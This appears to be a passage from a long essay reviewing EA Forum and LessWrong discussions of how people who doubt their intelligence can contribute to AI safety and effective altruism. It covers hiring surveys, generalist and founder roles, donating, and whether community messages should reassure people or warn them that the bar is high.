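Another commenter wondered why rejection upset people so much. They argued that if someone better takes the job, the problem gets solved sooner and the rejected applicant is free to do the next most useful thing, as if they had "got a clone for free". The commenter suspected that many applicants really wanted prominence in the community. Others were more sympathetic and replied that people need to feel relevant before they can help anyone. The clone argument works only if the applicant can find that next thing and afford to do it.

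### Suggestions for people who are "not smart/technical" enough

A LessWrong user asked how people can help if they lack the intelligence or technical skill for AI research. The user suggested keeping researchers healthy and productive by cooking for them, monitoring their health, or keeping them company when they feel low. The user also recommended drugs that might slow ageing, and reducing pollution from lead and microplastics.

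A good cook could save researchers time, but no one in the thread said which researchers want one or who would pay. Whether to take drugs is a question for a doctor. Reducing pollution would help everybody, but any effect on AI safety would be far too indirect to measure. The questioner also claimed that in the right communities, knowing what matters can make up for 1.5 standard deviations of intelligence, but gave no evidence for the figure.

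The suggestion about mentoring gifted young people is more concrete. The questioner's example was Danielle Strachman, who managed the Thiel Fellowship, a programme that pays young people to pursue projects instead of university. She admitted that she had at first felt like an impostor among the fellows. This shows that a mentor needn't be cleverer than the people they mentor, although Strachman's job put her in touch with the fellows.

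The shortest and most useful answer in the thread lists operations, movement-building, communication, website work and policy, all jobs that organisations recognise and sometimes pay for. Elsewhere on LessWrong, someone suggested reading what safety researchers say they like least about their working days, then offering to take over one task, such as sorting email. This suggestion is specific enough to try this week, and the researcher can easily refuse.

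In *The Bar for Contributing to AI Safety is Lower than You Think*, Chris Leong (2024) emphasised being a good community member. He recommended humility, listening, emotional support, knowing when to speak, and giving feedback on other people's ideas. He thought these qualities could partly make up for lower intelligence, though he accepted that some minimum is needed. Kindness and good company are valuable, but feedback is the most concrete of his suggestions, because a newcomer can read a draft and mark every paragraph they couldn't follow.

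A reader of Leong's *The Bar for Contributing to AI Safety is Lower than You Think* replied that the bar is low for contributing but high for getting hired or paid. Leong's argument is much stronger as advice about volunteering than about careers. Even volunteers can misjudge what people want. When someone advised newcomers to comment on LessWrong posts about AI safety, another user objected that the site didn't need many comments from new users.

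*How can average people contribute to AI safety?* says that an average person can't realistically expect to become the next Paul Christiano but can still contribute. Its advice is for people like "the median LessWrong reader", who is unlikely to be average in education or interest in AI. Someone who already feels less able than LessWrong readers may feel that this reassurance isn't meant for them.

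### Are other jobs in AI safety easier to get?

Employers want people who aren't researchers. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of 38 people who run leading AI safety organisations. They had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. European citizenship doesn't depend on talent, and one to three years of policy experience was often enough.

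*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* examines three years of advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board. Advertisements for leadership roles most often listed management skills combined with operations, strategy or policy, and relatively few emphasized research or technical skills. AI laboratories also wanted people who knew about information security. The advertisements show what employers ask for, but not how many good people apply.

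The evidence on that point conflicts. Neav Topaz and colleagues (2026) report in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* that an advertisement for a research job typically attracts dozens of qualified applicants. An advertisement for a non-research job may attract hundreds of applications, but only up to five from people who meet the core requirements. They counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and roughly seven programmes for everyone else, with about 300 places.

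Topaz and colleagues were announcing a residency for such generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. They also required strong commitment to the mission and good knowledge of AI safety. A capable administrator who had just heard of the field would probably not know enough to qualify, however intelligent they were.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who hire or match candidates. Some posts stayed empty for months, yet one organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance, far more than Topaz and colleagues estimated.

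The interviewees offered several explanations. Some employers would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. Others struggled to interpret experience from outside the field, or asked about events and programmes only insiders would know. Some applicants used AI to write CVs they couldn't back up in conversation, and some people with impressive records did badly in work trials. Even if 90% of the 670 applications were worthless, 67 people would still have been competing for one job.

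*AI safety is maturing* drew on seven interviews and one written response from people at AI safety organisations, and found that these organisations most often hired generalists through personal connections. Several participants thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, but that the judgement needed to run an organisation takes years to develop. One such hire, with no background in the field, had quickly made their organisation much more efficient. A commenter who had run a small AI safety group doubted that others could learn so fast without a lot of individual mentoring. Both interview studies are small, and the researchers were generalists trying to enter the field.

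Emily Marais (2026) describes six months of trying to move into AI safety as a freelance web designer in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. She volunteered to redesign an events page for one organisation and an entire website for another, while supporting herself with commercial work. Advisers and people at a conference repeatedly told her that the field needed her skills. By June she had promising leads but no paid contract.

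Marais worried that people who cared about the cause and needed experience might end up working for free for too long. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* blamed this on too many candidates and too little money. Someone trying to hire generalists said that, instead of following the usual advice to write in public, applicants should demonstrate success at the job they wanted. Marais had done that, and her experience suggests that good work for two organisations may not be enough, though six months is a short time to change fields.

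Of the 18 professionals in the interview study, seven came to feel they could not keep investing in the move. Three had obtained grants or paid fellowships. These people had 15 years' experience on average, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain all their difficulties. Anyone considering unpaid work would benefit from agreeing on a small task they can finish and a date to stop.

### Recruiting others and starting organisations

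Some funders think people can do more by bringing others into the field than by doing research themselves. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has roughly doubled their own impact. The writer is on a team at Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, that paid out over $150 million in 2025. In a 2023 survey, 60 per cent of respondents who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, named a project the team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers.

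The survey suggests that such projects matter, but it does not show that each one doubled anybody's impact. Several influences can contribute to the same person's career, and some respondents would have entered the field anyway. The funder was also evaluating its own grants. Still, organising a student group or a conference takes different abilities from research, and a patient, reliable person might do it better than a brilliant one.

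One commenter guessed that half of the people who start AI safety work in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, but agreed that this applied much less to policy and communication. If so, newcomers who can explain a technical risk to an official may have more time to become useful than those learning to run experiments.

Founding an organisation is a harder alternative. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd argues that the field gives founders and field-builders too little status compared with researchers, and so loses people who might have created jobs for others. He founded an organisation himself and acknowledges the conflict of interest. One commenter agreed that many more people should start organisations but found the arguments weak, and thought that many of the best founders had also written a lot and developed a good understanding of the problems.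 For someone who doubts their ability, founding isn't an easier version of research, since a founder has to raise money and may be responsible for other people's salaries.

### Careers elsewhere, and giving money

In *The career and the community* (2019), Richard Ngo argued that most effective altruists should spend at least the first few years of their careers building skills, contacts and credentials instead of trying to work for EA organisations. He thought social pressure pushed graduates towards those organisations. He also called the phrase "talent-constrained" very misleading, because it had led talented but inexperienced graduates to expect jobs they couldn't get. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note to its 2015 article on talent gaps, saying that it was much more useful to name the particular skills a problem needed.

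A career elsewhere can lead to AI safety. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by someone who ran a school in Abu Dhabi for ten years, worked in evaluation and consulting, and then moved into a full-time AI safety job. Along the way, they gave the director of an AI safety organisation weekly advice on leadership, which few graduates could have done, however well they did at university.

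Other people may do more good by staying in their current work. A commenter on the capacity-building essay had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills, and asked why someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless should switch. Another commenter replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. Both could be right, because whether someone should switch depends on how well they would do in the new job and how much their current work would suffer without them.

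People with money to spare can donate, which requires neither exceptional intelligence nor an employer's approval. Someone who earns $45,000 a year and gives away a tenth donates $4,500 a year. In recent years GiveWell has estimated the cost of saving a life through its best charities at roughly $3,000 to $5,500, so thirty years of these donations might save about thirty lives.

Small donations are harder to use well in AI safety. The same $4,500 is 0.003 per cent of what the Coefficient Giving team gave in 2025, and paying a full-time researcher for a year costs many times more. A small donor can do better by funding something a large funder would miss, such as a train fare to a conference for a promising student they know. A commenter on the capacity-building essay expected much more money from Anthropic's donors, which would make good people scarcer relative to funding. That money could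 also pay for some of the work that people like Marais now do for free.

### What groups of high achievers may lack

Jeffrey Kursonis argued in *EA needs Life-Veterans and "Less Smart" people* that effective altruism should want a wider mix of people for its own sake. A group made up only of young, gifted people doesn't know how most people see the world. He thought older members could bring the judgement that comes from failure and hardship, and help younger ones who feel guilty about buying an ice cream when the money could have gone to a sick child.

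Kursonis wrote after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. He thought more experienced leaders would have looked harder at where the money came from. This is plausible but hard to prove, because FTX also deceived professional investors with decades of experience, including the venture capital firm Sequoia.

A 57-year-old commenter agreed that EA was somewhat ageist. Someone who changes direction at 60 can offer expertise and contacts immediately, and may be more likely to stay than a young recruit. Some people defend recruiting the young because a 20-year-old has 50 working years left and a 60-year-old perhaps ten, but the 20-year-old may lose interest after two years.

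Some evidence suggests that AI safety organisations overlook such people. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience commented on the interview study that several people had described former government employees as too rigid and rule-bound for the field. The worker replied that public health staff constantly have to make decisions with too little information. Outsiders can also be suspicious of the field. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares academics' old distrust of it to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

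These examples are better evidence for including people with varied experience than for including "less smart" people. A school principal or a public health official may be very intelligent, and Kursonis offers no example of a decision that improved because someone of average intelligence was present. People from outside elite universities also don't share one point of view. Two commenters who had experienced poverty disagreed sharply about which of EA's social norms made people like them unwelcome.

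Kursonis had helped to lead the Emerging Church, a network of young American Christians who wanted a less restrictive religion. Its leaders, mostly white men, eventually stepped aside and invited a far more diverse group to take over, but the new group never came together and the movement fizzled out. For effective altruism, he instead recommended bringing in experienced people to work alongside the existing staff, so that they would be present when important decisions were made.

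## Should communities reassure people or tell them the bar is high?

Many people who replied to Olivia Addy's 2022 post *EA for dumb people?* told her that she wasn't dumb. A few thought she deserved a blunter answer.

### The reassuring replies

The most popular answer came from Luke Muehlhauser (*All of lukeprog's Comments + Replies*), who ten years earlier, as head of the institute that became MIRI, had proposed recruiting at the mathematics olympiad. He told Addy that he had dropped out of a psychology degree at the University of Minnesota and had spent his whole EA career with people who were mostly "very likely smarter than I am". Many EA Forum posts needed background or quantitative ability he didn't have, and he mostly skipped them. This sometimes made him insecure, but he tried to concentrate on being excited to help.

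Someone who had never met lukeprog replied that he seemed one of the most intimidatingly smart people in the movement. Another commenter pointed out that lukeprog had written a report of more than 100 pages on consciousness, possibly the best resource on the subject online. A reader might take comfort from his lack of a degree, then find the report and feel worse. The commenter thought lukeprog was sincerely modest, but found it even more intimidating that he too looked up to people he thought were smarter.

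His example is therefore weak evidence of how someone of average ability would do. It does give Addy a reason to doubt that her trouble with the Forum was a sign she didn't belong, since a successful researcher couldn't follow much of it either.

Other people tried to reassure her about universities. One commenter wrote that most people in EA hadn't been to famous ones, guessed that 4 per cent had dropped out, and listed some accomplished dropouts, including Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. The list had the same weakness as Muehlhauser's own story. One person on it, the journalist Kelsey Piper, had in fact graduated, and someone who confirmed this added that Piper was "absurdly smart".

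Another commenter offered more helpful evidence, quoting a 2015 article by the philosopher Joseph Heath. Heath wrote that the top ten American universities together had room for fewer than 60,000 undergraduates, while the University of Toronto alone had over 68,000. Harvard and its rivals have too few places for the majority of able people to have gone there.

The longest reply came from someone who grew up in British public housing, started university at 24 and now works on AI law. They told Addy, "You're not dumb at all", though they seem to have had only her post to go on. They also argued that if a post meant for the whole community is hard to follow, the writer is at fault. When they were given £800 to buy 40 items at £20 each for an EA group, they said, they negotiated a bulk discount so they could return some of the money, while other organisers just paid the asking price. This example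 is more reassuring than the compliment because it shows a specific way someone with a different background was useful.

### The case for saying that ability matters

Linch, another Forum member, wrote a reply that they expected to sound boring or annoying. They thought that people in EA were noticeably smarter than the general population, that intelligence matters for doing good, and that the way the community is set up makes it matter more. They concluded that someone less intelligent than the average member should expect to do less good, on average, than other members. Linch said the same of people who were less driven or altruistic, or who had a smaller financial safety net. Such people could still do a lot of good in absolute terms, but the community was "not (currently) set up well" for many of them, and they should expect to struggle.

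Linch had also claimed that most people know roughly how smart they are, but withdrew this after a reply from Max Daniel. Daniel argued that people judge themselves fairly well against their peers but badly against the whole population, because rich countries sort people by education and few graduates know many people from the bottom third. Addy called herself average, but she had a degree, which only about 38 per cent of American adults over 25 have. Linch agreed that she was more likely to be above average than below. Daniel probably overstated how well people judge themselves against their peers, since self-estimates correlate only loosely with test scores.

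One reader found Linch's comment upsetting and said that in Addy's place they would have felt pushed away. Linch replied that the comment was "more kind to say, in the long run" than casual reassurance, which Linch thought made it harder for people to understand their situation. Linch found some of the encouragement tone-deaf, such as the suggestion that someone with a sociology degree could therefore work as a sociologist in EA. Linch had been to a non-elite American college and knew what jobs people with non-technical degrees tended to get. Linch would not be very sad if some readers correctly decided that the community wasn't for them, but would be sad if they gave up on doing good. Linch also acknowledged that people can become too fond of telling "harsh truths" and drive others away by mistake.

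Melchin's experience supports Linch's view. The glowing feedback she got when she joined helped persuade her that an EA organisation would employ her, and she later lost years looking for such a job. But the 2002 page about seed AI programmers was very blunt, and some of the people it put off turned out to be useful. Encouragement and discouragement can both mislead people when nobody has looked at their work.

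Linch's claims were about averages, so Addy couldn't learn much about herself from them. Linch also mixed a claim about ability with one about how the community is organised, which its members could change. Linch admitted this, but said they weren't working on changing it and that the person objecting probably wasn't either.

Another commenter objected to treating intelligence as a single, fixed thing and brought up the racist history of IQ testing. Linch replied that people define humour differently too, but it's still reasonable for someone to say they aren't funny enough to be a professional comedian. The commenter argued more convincingly that someone who knows less than other members today may catch up if they have time to learn at their own pace.

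Addy seems to have easily accepted that other people were better suited to some jobs. In a later comment, she wrote that the jobs EA promoted felt out of reach, and that she probably shouldn't get upset about this because others would do them better. She wanted the movement to put more emphasis on helping each person find out how they could do the most good, and neither reassurance nor being told the bar is high would have given her that help.

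### Wider groups around a small one

Some commenters looked for a way to welcome more people without changing what the most committed members do. One proposed a small, close-knit group that can move quickly, surrounded by wider groups for anyone who cares about helping others effectively. Giving What We Can, with its pledge to donate, was already something like this.

The commenter acknowledged that an organiser with twenty hours can either spend an hour each with twenty people or spend all that time with one very curious person who has a lot of objections. But organisers can usually find five minutes to make a newcomer feel welcome. Someone who had strongly agreed with Linch liked the idea that people who leave should at least be glad they came.

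Muehlhauser's views fit this arrangement too. He wrote elsewhere on the Forum that EA Global, the movement's main conference, should perhaps double or triple in size but not be fully open. A wider group might suit people who want company and ideas, but it would do less for someone like Addy, who already donated and wanted a career. If the inner group keeps most of the jobs and prestige, people in the outer group may still feel they failed to get in.

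Another commenter used arithmetic to argue for recruiting more people. Suppose an exceptional person multiplies a project's value by 100, and a useful one multiplies it by 1.1. Matching seven exceptional people would then take about 338 useful ones, since 1.1³³⁸ ≈ 100⁷. The commenter thought the 338 might be easier to find. A hiring committee with one post to fill should still look for the best person, but a whole movement has many possible roles.

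A sceptic replied that Apple's 300th employee would find it much harder than its fifth to raise the share price by 10 per cent. The answer does depend heavily on assuming that every newcomer adds 10 per cent to everything that came before. If each useful person instead adds a tenth of the project's original value, and each exceptional one adds 99 times that value, it takes 6,930 useful people to match the seven exceptional ones (7 × 99 ÷ 0.1), and the larger group would also need managing.

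### Scott Alexander's defence of innate talent

Most of the people who reassured Addy played down differences in ability. In *The Parable of the Talents* (2015), Scott Alexander instead tried to console people by insisting that those differences are real. He had written about how heritable IQ is and how high eminent scientists score, and some readers found this personally depressing, a reaction he thought was backwards.

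When people discuss obesity, depression or poverty, they usually consider it kinder to blame biology or bad luck than a lack of willpower. But when they discuss intellectual achievement, they think it kind to tell someone that they could succeed if they tried harder. Alexander saw no good reason for the exception. His example was Srinivasa Ramanujan, one of the greatest mathematicians in history, who grew up in a one-room house in India and taught himself from borrowed books. If talent played no part, anyone begging on an American street could have done the same with a library card, and would be to blame for not having done so.

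Alexander then described his own schooling, where he won prizes in English for essays he had thrown together but scraped a C− in calculus after what he called a herculean effort. If results depended only on effort, he would have deserved praise for English and criticism for calculus, even though he had worked far harder at calculus. His younger brother took up the piano and was soon the best in the class, and the praise made him want to practise more. Alexander's own playing sounded bad, so he got less praise, practised less and eventually gave up. In his account, even willingness to practise depends partly on talent, because practice is more rewarding for people who improve quickly.

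The essay appeals to people who feel guilty about not working on the most important problems because Alexander addresses that guilt in his own case. He believed that research against ageing could save an enormous number of lives, but when he tried biology research, he was bad at it and miserable. He reasoned that if anyone could succeed with enough determination, his failure would make him "a monster", but if people differ in aptitude, he could become a doctor with a clear conscience.

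He also argued that nobody can escape feeling inadequate by becoming smarter. Some of his readers felt stupid beside him, he felt stupid beside the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Aaronson was in awe of Terence Tao. In a survey of the blog's readers, the first percentile for IQ was about 116, which is the 85th percentile of the general population. Readers reported their own scores, so the real figure may be lower, but people well above average can evidently still feel stupid.

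Alexander's argument ends with people who could never become scientists, however much encouragement they got. As a psychiatrist, he had patients who couldn't work out 100 minus 7. Telling a discouraged reader "you're not worthless, because you could still be a great scientist" implies that those patients are worthless. He concluded that people should stop tying worth to intelligence.

### Does this encourage people to give up too soon?

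Alexander began the essay with a warning that it was "not good for growth mindset", the belief that people can develop their abilities. Several commenters thought he had misread his own example. An experienced mathematics tutor wrote that almost anyone with an IQ about two standard deviations above average can fully understand basic calculus, as can most people one standard deviation above. Given Alexander's good mathematics test score and obvious talent for logic, the tutor suspected that years of mediocre teaching had left him with misunderstandings that a good tutor could correct.

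The tutor offered three questions to check this, such as explaining to a bright twelve-year-old why Pythagoras's theorem is true. Someone who had mostly got As in calculus at a very selective university wasn't sure they could answer any of them, so the questions may be a poor test of what was holding Alexander back. A third commenter had been bad at mathematics at school and took up physics at 30. A professor taught them calculus from the beginning, as though they were watching Newton invent it, and it suddenly made sense.

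One late success and a tutor's guess show a gap in Alexander's argument, though they don't show that he would have learned calculus. He mostly weighs effort against innate talent, but bad teaching is a third possibility. Pupils can't be blamed for bad teaching either, but unlike a lack of talent, it gives them a reason to try again with a better teacher. The same applies to poverty, illness or a bad first supervisor. So people can stop blaming themselves without deciding that they lack the ability.

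Heritability doesn't settle the question either, because it describes how much of the difference between people in a population is associated with genetic differences, not how much any one person would gain from better teaching.

Even if only effort counted, guilt about not doing the most important work could still be excessive. A doctor who works full-time has few hours left for research on ageing, and no one can attempt every important job. Alexander's strongest conclusion, that people's worth shouldn't depend on intelligence, doesn't require any theory of where intelligence comes from.

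His rule was to try his best and not give up at the first difficulty, but to accept being mediocre at something he hated and found hard at every step. That is sensible for the piano, but early research can feel like that for months because the beginner lacks information or help, so the rule should apply there only after a fair trial.

The biblical parable in his title also warns against quitting early. In Matthew's Gospel, a master gives three servants five, two and one talents, which were large sums of money. The first two invest theirs and earn the same praise, though one ends up with much more. The third buries his and explains that he was afraid. The master punishes him for doing nothing with it, though he had received the least.

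### Career advice and "collateral damage"

In November 2019 Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, answered questions from the public on the EA Forum. One person had noticed how often he called people smart or dumb, and felt "a bit sad and left out" because they thought they were probably not one of the smart ones. They asked what he thought about the angst in EA over intelligence, jobs and status.

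Shlegeris thought EA should probably keep its advice fairly simple, for example that talented graduates should do X and Y, but that such advice causes "collateral damage" because people who try and don't succeed feel bad about themselves. He said he felt really sad about this, but he didn't know what to do about it and preferred to defer to people whose judgement he trusted. He suggested that lots of different people could do great work by improving local groups.

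Someone else in the discussion compared EA to a football team made up of strikers and would-be strikers, with nobody in midfield. Another person replied that if a coach doesn't know who is talented, and great strikers matter most, it makes sense to have 80 per cent of the players train as strikers and cut most of them later. This may produce the best team, but it leaves many players trained for a position they will never play. A coach who follows this plan should at least tell the players their chances and help them prepare for something else.

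In *Towards Better EA Career Advice* (2018), Forum user lexande asked 80,000 Hours for much the same thing. 80,000 Hours' career reviews rated how easy it was to compete for a job from 1 to 5, but didn't explain what the numbers meant. lexande also wanted concrete advice on backup plans, since most readers would end up following them. The last resorts 80,000 Hours suggested included moving in with one's parents and working at a deli, but lexande pointed out that not everyone has parents who can take them in, and that the deli might not hire them.

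Many of lexande's friends said that the 80,000 Hours site left them demoralised. Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that they regretted this, but that other readers had become more motivated and nobody knew the overall effect. They had chosen to focus on filling a small number of crucial jobs because they thought this would do more good than general careers advice. One commenter suspected that discouraging people who were never going to change the world might still be justified, but disliked the idea. Another doubted that it was justified, because someone who could have done extraordinary work might leave early if the advice seemed indifferent to what would happen to them if they failed.

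### How accurate is the warning?

In an EA Forum post, Craig Green argues for being blunt. He tells people considering a mid-career move to an EA organisation to pause if they wouldn't get into an Ivy League university or one of the biggest technology companies. His reasons are that the organisations have high standards and few openings, and that readers' time is limited. He doesn't say such a move is impossible, and he offers to talk with people about other ways to live by their values.

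This could save someone a year of hopeless applications, but it doesn't distinguish between two reasons for rejection. Most capable applicants will fail if there are few openings, and they should keep their other options open without thinking less of themselves. Applicants who can't meet the standard need a different role. Admission to an Ivy League university is also a crude guide to who would make a good office manager or policy adviser at 40.

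Even experts disagree about where the bar is. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* says that in early 2018 some key people in AI safety thought researchers should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. The organisation's published advice said the top ten, so someone who could get into the eighth-best programme but no higher would have met its standard but not the stricter one. Some people it had advised in 2017 were still following older recommendations, and it wasn't confident enough in the new ones to tell them to switch.

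Readers can also take a warning as harsher than its author intended. One person in the Shlegeris discussion thought that 99 per cent of people had almost no chance in the careers 80,000 Hours prioritised. A staff member replied that the category was much broader and included 161 AI policy jobs then on the organisation's job board.

### What organisations could do, and what they have tried

Advertisements could describe a job's tasks and required skills, as lexande wanted. The experiments on brilliance messages suggest this would put fewer people off. Some employers have set standards like this, such as the ability to reproduce a machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. But no AI safety or EA organisation seems to have tested how such wording affects who applies.

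MATS, Pivotal and SPAR already publish admission figures. These help applicants plan, but they reflect how many people compete for each place as well as how high the programme's standards are. A programme could help applicants distinguish the two by also saying how many of those it rejected it would have accepted with more mentors. It is not known whether published rates deter good applicants or console those who miss out.

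Organisations can avoid sending false signals with little effort, though giving feedback takes more staff time. About 200 people filled in an 80,000 Hours online form for those interested in becoming China specialists, which went to an outside contractor. 80,000 Hours found that at least one of them, and probably more, believed they had applied for its main advice service and been turned down. It thought that not hearing back might have hurt people's morale and even kept some out of effective altruism, so it redirected the form and asked the contractor to send clear rejections. ML4Good goes further by sending different letters to different kinds of applicant, but no published study compares what people do after receiving a specific letter with what they do after a standard one.

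Organisations could also show newcomers a wider range of contributors. Linch suggested role models like the people in *Strangers Drowning*, Larissa MacFarquhar's book about extreme altruists, instead of top researchers and entrepreneurs. The commenter who had listed successful dropouts once planned to interview some, but thought the interviews would work better with well-known, high-status people. Interviews with such people would have the same problem as Muehlhauser's reassurance. An interview with a competent but little-known event organiser would probably help more.

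80,000 Hours has tried something close to this. When it noticed that readers were focusing too much on jobs at EA organisations, it published a post about the alternatives. That wasn't enough, so it recorded podcast episodes on the subject and added many more jobs at other organisations to its job board. It doesn't report whether readers' plans changed as a result.

80,000 Hours once checked what people thought it believed, in an informal poll in early 2020. Highly engaged members of the community thought it valued AI careers, relative to its other long-term priorities, two to five times as much as its staff did. It gave more prominence to other problems, but avoided a blunt correction because an earlier post about earning to give had made a much stronger impression than it intended. By July 2022 it thought its recent articles were more likely to understate the priority it gave to AI.

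An organisation could copy that poll to find out cheaply how newcomers understand a message about ability. It could ask them what standard they think a job requires, compare their answers with the hiring manager's, and repeat the question after changing the advertisement. To learn whether the new wording helped, it would also have to contact the same people a year later, including those who had left.
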